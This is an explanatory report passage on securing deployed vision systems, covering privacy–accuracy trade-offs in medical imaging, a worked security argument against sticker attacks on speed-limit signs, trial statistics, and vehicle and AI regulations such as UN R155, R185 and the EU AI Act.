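At ε = 1, this network lost 9 points on X-rays and 14 on retinal images. Other methods do better. The best private X-ray result Mokhtari and colleagues list is 86.3 at ε = 1 and 89.2 at ε = 8, compared with 93.7 for the best model without privacy. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports almost no loss at ε = 0.5 on handwritten digits, but that task is much easier. Good results on everyday pictures do not carry over to medical images either. A network that reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 had an AUC of only 71.0 on retinal images.

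A buyer also needs to know what counts as one record, because the guarantee is weaker for a person who appears in several. The X-ray collection has 224,316 images of 64,540 patients, and its guarantee covers one image. For a patient with four images, ε rises from 1 to 4, and the factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to about 55. In a driving fleet's data, the same pedestrian may appear in thousands of frames. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) aims for guarantees that cover a person's identity rather than a single image.

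#### Why a large ε may still help

At ε = 8 the guarantee rules out almost nothing, but known attacks may still fail. The proof assumes a worst-case attacker who knows every other record, sees the noisy gradient at every step and targets the most exposed record. A real attacker usually sees only the finished model. Clipping also reduces the influence of unusual images, which LiRA detects most easily. Carlini and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training with guarantees too weak to be meaningful in theory might still stop their attack.

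This protection is only empirical, so a better attack could defeat it. A developer who chooses ε = 8 should report both ε and the results of a strong membership attack. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer consider the accuracy lost to differential privacy unjustified in most cases, since even one percentage point can matter in diagnosis. For many models, pretraining and reducing overfitting are sensible first steps. But they guarantee nothing to patients with unusual scans, so a hospital that publishes a model trained only on people with a stigmatised disease has a much stronger reason to accept the loss of accuracy.

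### Where privacy and robustness conflict

Adversarial training can make a model leak more about its training data because the model has to fit every small variation of each training image, which gives that image more influence on the weights. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that all six robust training methods it tested made it easier to infer whether an image was in the training set (membership inference). In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022), adversarial training raised the share of CIFAR-100 training images identified as members from 34.17% to 60.23%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

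The ordinary model in the 2022 test already leaked far more than the carefully trained ones from 2026, so the increase may be smaller today. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) examines how the effect depends on the amount of training data and the size of the changes used in training. A team that hardens a medical or face model should repeat the membership test afterwards, because the earlier result no longer applies.

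Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the server cannot check them for poisoning, and one malicious car could try to plant a backdoor unnoticed. Each car can attach a cryptographic proof that its update is below a size limit, which restricts the damage without revealing the update. A small poisoned update would still pass, so the developer also has to test the combined model for backdoors.

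## Showing that a deployed system is secure enough

A developer who has tested a vision system still has to persuade others, such as an approval authority, a hospital or a bank, that the results justify its use. Developers usually do this with a security argument, which states a claim about the system and links it to evidence. Test reports alone are not enough because they do not show which threats the developer left out.

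### A worked argument for speed-limit signs

Suppose a car reads speed-limit signs and adjusts its cruise control to match. A short security argument for this function could look like this, with invented figures:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight, on mapped roads and at up to 60 km/h, a sticker on a 50 km/h sign makes the car adopt a higher limit in fewer than 2% of passes |
| Threat | A stranger who has studied a copy of the model can cover up to 10% of the sign but cannot touch the car |
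| Test | The team searches for the sticker that works best against the complete function, including sign memory and the map check, and drives past it 300 times. It also makes 100 passes with a bare sign and 100 with a plain sticker |
| Result | The car never adopts a higher limit. It reads the bare sign correctly in 99 passes. The attack sticker misleads the model alone in 40% of frames, and the plain one in 1% |
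| Remaining risk | Night, rain, larger stickers, projected light and unmapped roads |
| Monitoring | Cars report places where the camera and the map disagree, and staff review repeated reports |
| Response | Staff ask the road authority to replace the sign, tell cars to use the map's limit there, and investigate the model |

An assessor should first compare the claim with how customers will use the car. This claim concerns the speed the car adopts, which matters more than the model's output, but it does not cover night driving. The manufacturer has to test the function at night, switch it off at night, or explain why the risk is acceptable.

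The 40% figure shows that the sticker was a real attack and that sign memory or the map check stopped it. If the sticker had never misled the model, the 300 uneventful passes might only mean that the team had designed a poor sticker. The assessor should also check that the team tested the software version that customers will receive.

### How many trials are enough

If an attack never succeeds in *n* independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as

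*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at 95% confidence. At that rate, a run of *n* failures would happen only 5% of the time.

| Trials without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 300 passes therefore support the claim of less than 2%. The claim would still hold after one success, which would raise the limit to about 1.6%, but not after two, which would raise it to 2.1%.

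The formula is easy to misuse. If the team had divided its 300 passes equally among six stickers, the limit for each sticker would be 5.8%, and an attacker would choose the most effective one. Repeated passes also may not be independent. Suppose the team prints ten copies of a sticker and drives past each one 30 times. If success depends almost entirely on print quality, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300, and the limit is 26%.

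Even a low success rate can matter on a busy road. If 2,000 cars with this function pass the altered sign each day, a rate of 1% means 20 of them adopt the wrong limit.

### What the vehicle rules require

The main cybersecurity rule for vehicles is UN Regulation No. 155 (R155), which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to have a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years, and a separate approval for each vehicle type. The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment and "appropriate and sufficient" tests. The approval authority then checks the documents and tests a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer, concentrating on high risks. R155 does not specify a number of trials or a maximum success rate for attacks.

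Whether R155 covers a sticker on a road sign is debatable, because the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components". The closest entries in its list of threats are false satellite-positioning messages, interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the data a sensor collects, for example with a magnet. But manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an assessor can ask why a risk assessment for a camera-based function leaves out altered signs.

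The table compares R155 with the other main rules and standards for vehicles.

| Instrument | What it asks for | Does it cover attacks on learned perception? |
|---|---|---|
| UN R155 | Management of cyber risks, testing and monitoring | Yes, if the manufacturer or authority considers them relevant |
| UN R156 | Secure and traceable software updates | It protects the delivery of a new model but does not test how the model behaves |
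| ISO/SAE 21434 | Threat analysis and security engineering over the vehicle's life | Its method can include them, but it sets no robustness test |
| ISO 21448 | Safety when a function performs poorly without any fault | No, it excludes cyber threats, though tests with dirty or damaged signs are still useful |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components, including their data and validation | It deals mainly with unintended errors |
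| UN R185 and GTR 26 | A safety case, tests and in-service reports for automated driving | They require cybersecurity but set no limit on attack success |

According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2024), the requirements of R155 correspond closely to those of ISO/SAE 21434. A manufacturer can therefore use the standard to organise its evidence for R155, but a statement that it follows the standard is not evidence of how often a sticker attack on a vehicle's vision system succeeds.

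ISO 21448 and the cybersecurity standards can leave a gap between them. A safety team may treat an altered road sign as an attack and leave it to the security team, which may treat it as a perception error because nobody has broken into the car. The manufacturer should make one team responsible for such cases.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It adopted nearly identical requirements under two agreements. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is for countries that write the rules into their own law, including the United States, Canada and China. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

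R185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under the United Nations (2026) notification of 30 July, it will be considered adopted and take effect unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects it to take effect in January 2027.

The manufacturer has to show that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026) explains that the evidence must combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data, and that the manufacturer must keep monitoring its cars after approval. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that cars must have cybersecurity and software-update capabilities, and that regulators audit whether the manufacturer's test scenarios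 cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Researchers have studied altered road signs for long enough that they count as foreseeable, although the manufacturer and the regulator may disagree about how many kinds to test.

The draft rules set no single performance figure that a car must reach, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A guidance document from November 2026 is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that Japan has asked for a review of end-to-end driving models because it is difficult to see how they reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or trace the cause of an accident. In an attack test, the assessor may therefore be able to measure what an end-to-end car does but not identify which part of it stopped the attack.

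In the United States, the road-safety regulator NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will accept comments until at least July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters for the guidance, including ones on safety cases and testing methods, but none has cybersecurity in its title.

### Face recognition, robots and medical devices

Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses attacks on models more directly than the vehicle rules do. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pretrained models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The Act sets no numerical threshold for meeting these requirements, so an assessor still needs a quantitative claim.

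The EU postponed these requirements in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, which was in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The biometric category includes software that searches for faces in a street, but not a check that only confirms a person's claimed identity, so a bank's selfie check may fall outside it.

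Article 15 does not bind car manufacturers directly, because the EU regulates vehicle safety through its approval system. EU lawmakers must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules, so the 2028 date does not by itself create a robustness test for cars. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) also lists a special case for machinery and a mechanism for relief in particular sectors, so makers of robots and medical devices should check which rules apply to their product before relying on the general dates.

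In the United States, makers of connected medical devices must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, including a way for outsiders to report them. FDA guidance recommends a threat model and several kinds of security testing, and a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices includes data poisoning and evasion among the threats to consider. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it will probably have to justify its own approach.

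Biometric standards give more detail on testing. ISO/IEC 30107-3 explains how to test liveness detection and requires a separate error rate for each type of fake, so that good results against paper photographs cannot hide poor results against masks. It does not set a pass mark, so a certification scheme or the buyer has to choose one. Injected video still needs a separate test.

### Disclosure and updates

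Outside researchers find many of the flaws in deployed systems. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the developer time, often about 90 days, to respond before publishing it. A useful report on a vision system includes the product and software version, the attack pattern, the lighting and distances, and the numbers of successful and failed trials, so that the developer can judge how reliable the attack is.

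The developer may be unable to fix the model in 90 days. In ordinary software, an engineer can often find the faulty lines, correct them and confirm that the attack no longer works. A model's error comes from the combined effect of millions of weights, so there is no single faulty weight to correct. The developer can retrain the model on the reported sticker, but an attacker can then search for another one. As the earlier tests on stop signs showed, training against one kind of attack can also make a model weaker against others.

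Retraining can also change the model's behaviour on ordinary images. If a fleet reads 10 million signs a day and the new model gives a different answer for 0.1% of them, 10,000 readings a day will change. Some will be corrections and others new errors, so the developer has to repeat the ordinary tests as well as the attack tests. Other products built on the same public model may share the flaw, and their makers have to retrain their own models separately.

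A temporary safeguard is therefore often the best first response. The manufacturer can give the map more weight, limit the function to conditions where it still works, or switch it off. The manufacturer should tell users about the change, because a driver who expects the car to read signs may not notice that it no longer does.

R156 requires manufacturers to protect updates from tampering, record which software each vehicle has, and check whether an update affects an approved function. If it does, the authority may have to assess the vehicle again, which delays the fix but can catch new errors. The FDA's compromise for medical devices is to let a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes to a model and how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application.

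R155 also covers vehicles that are no longer in production, for as long as any remain in use. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 Germany asked who would meet such duties if a manufacturer went out of business. A fleet operator or hospital should ask the same question before buying, because the manufacturer may be the only one with the training data needed to repair the model.

### Monitoring and incident reports

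In the speed-limit example, cars report when the camera and the map disagree. Suppose the two disagree in 2% of passes at an ordinary sign. If five of 20 passing cars report a disagreement at the same sign, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that many reports at only about four signs in 100,000. An outdated map would produce the same pattern, so staff have to look at a picture of the sign before they call it an attack.

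After a suspected attack, investigators need the original camera frames, the readings from other sensors, the software version and, if possible, the object involved. With only a short summary that the car "failed to detect a sign", they cannot tell whether the cause was a sticker or glare. The company should delete the frames when the investigation ends, because they may show bystanders.

Under R155, manufacturers must report to the authority at least once a year on new attacks and confirm that their safeguards still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the manufacturer's certificate. For automated vehicles, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes that manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, a computer that runs some of the car's functions. Under this wording, a manufacturer might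 not report an attack that uses a sticker, because the sticker changes the camera's image but leaves the control unit intact. If the sticker caused a collision, the manufacturer would still have to report a safety event but might not identify it as an attack.

The UK has pointed out that R155 covers risks from a manufacturer's suppliers but does not specify how to manage risks from its customers. A robotaxi's operator is often one of these customers. Someone who breaks into the operator's systems could send the cars unauthorised requests, including an order to end automated driving. The UK proposes that manufacturers identify these risks and tell operators what minimum security they need.

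### Should regulators require attack tests?

Manufacturers generally prefer rules that assess how a company manages risk. CLEPA and OICA, the associations of parts suppliers and carmakers, argued in *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) that existing UN vehicle rules still worked for machine learning as carmakers then used it. OICA later opposed new UN requirements beyond the general AI rules that countries already have. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) argues that technology-neutral rules let suppliers support different vehicle designs instead of a single technical solution.

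This position has good practical reasons behind it. Attacks change faster than regulations, and manufacturers could soon train their models to pass a test that used a fixed set of stickers. A test for cameras may also make no sense for a car that relies on LiDAR. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that regulators audit how a manufacturer manages AI data, development, testing and changes. This would avoid AI tests for each product and a new approval for every model update, so a manufacturer could fix a flaw sooner.

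The argument for measuring robustness is that good procedures do not guarantee a good result. A review of the manufacturer's paperwork might not have revealed the two attacks that hid stop signs from one of the four commercial cars in every run. Buyers can also use measured results to compare products, which they cannot do with a certificate for a management system.

Process rules also depend on auditors who can judge the process. DfT's *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024) records a debate in which the UK noted that several UN regulations require a functional-safety assessment, but no UN framework exists for assessing AI in a safety-critical system. UNECE's *AI*, a proposal for a working group, also warns that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. The United States considered a full UN framework premature because the technology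 was still developing.

A reasonable compromise is to require measurements without prescribing the attacks. The manufacturer would state its threat model, test against attacks designed for its own product, and report the number of trials, the success rate and the conditions. An independent laboratory would add attacks the manufacturer had not seen and change them regularly. This would cost more than an audit, and manufacturers' results would not be fully comparable, but training a model to pass the tests would be much harder.

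Authorities could ask for attack tests on sign recognition without waiting for a new regulation, because R155 already lets them test high-risk functions. It also requires them to tell each other what minimum performance levels they have adopted. If only one authority asked for such tests, manufacturers might seek approval in another country, so the levels would have to be similar across countries to have much effect.
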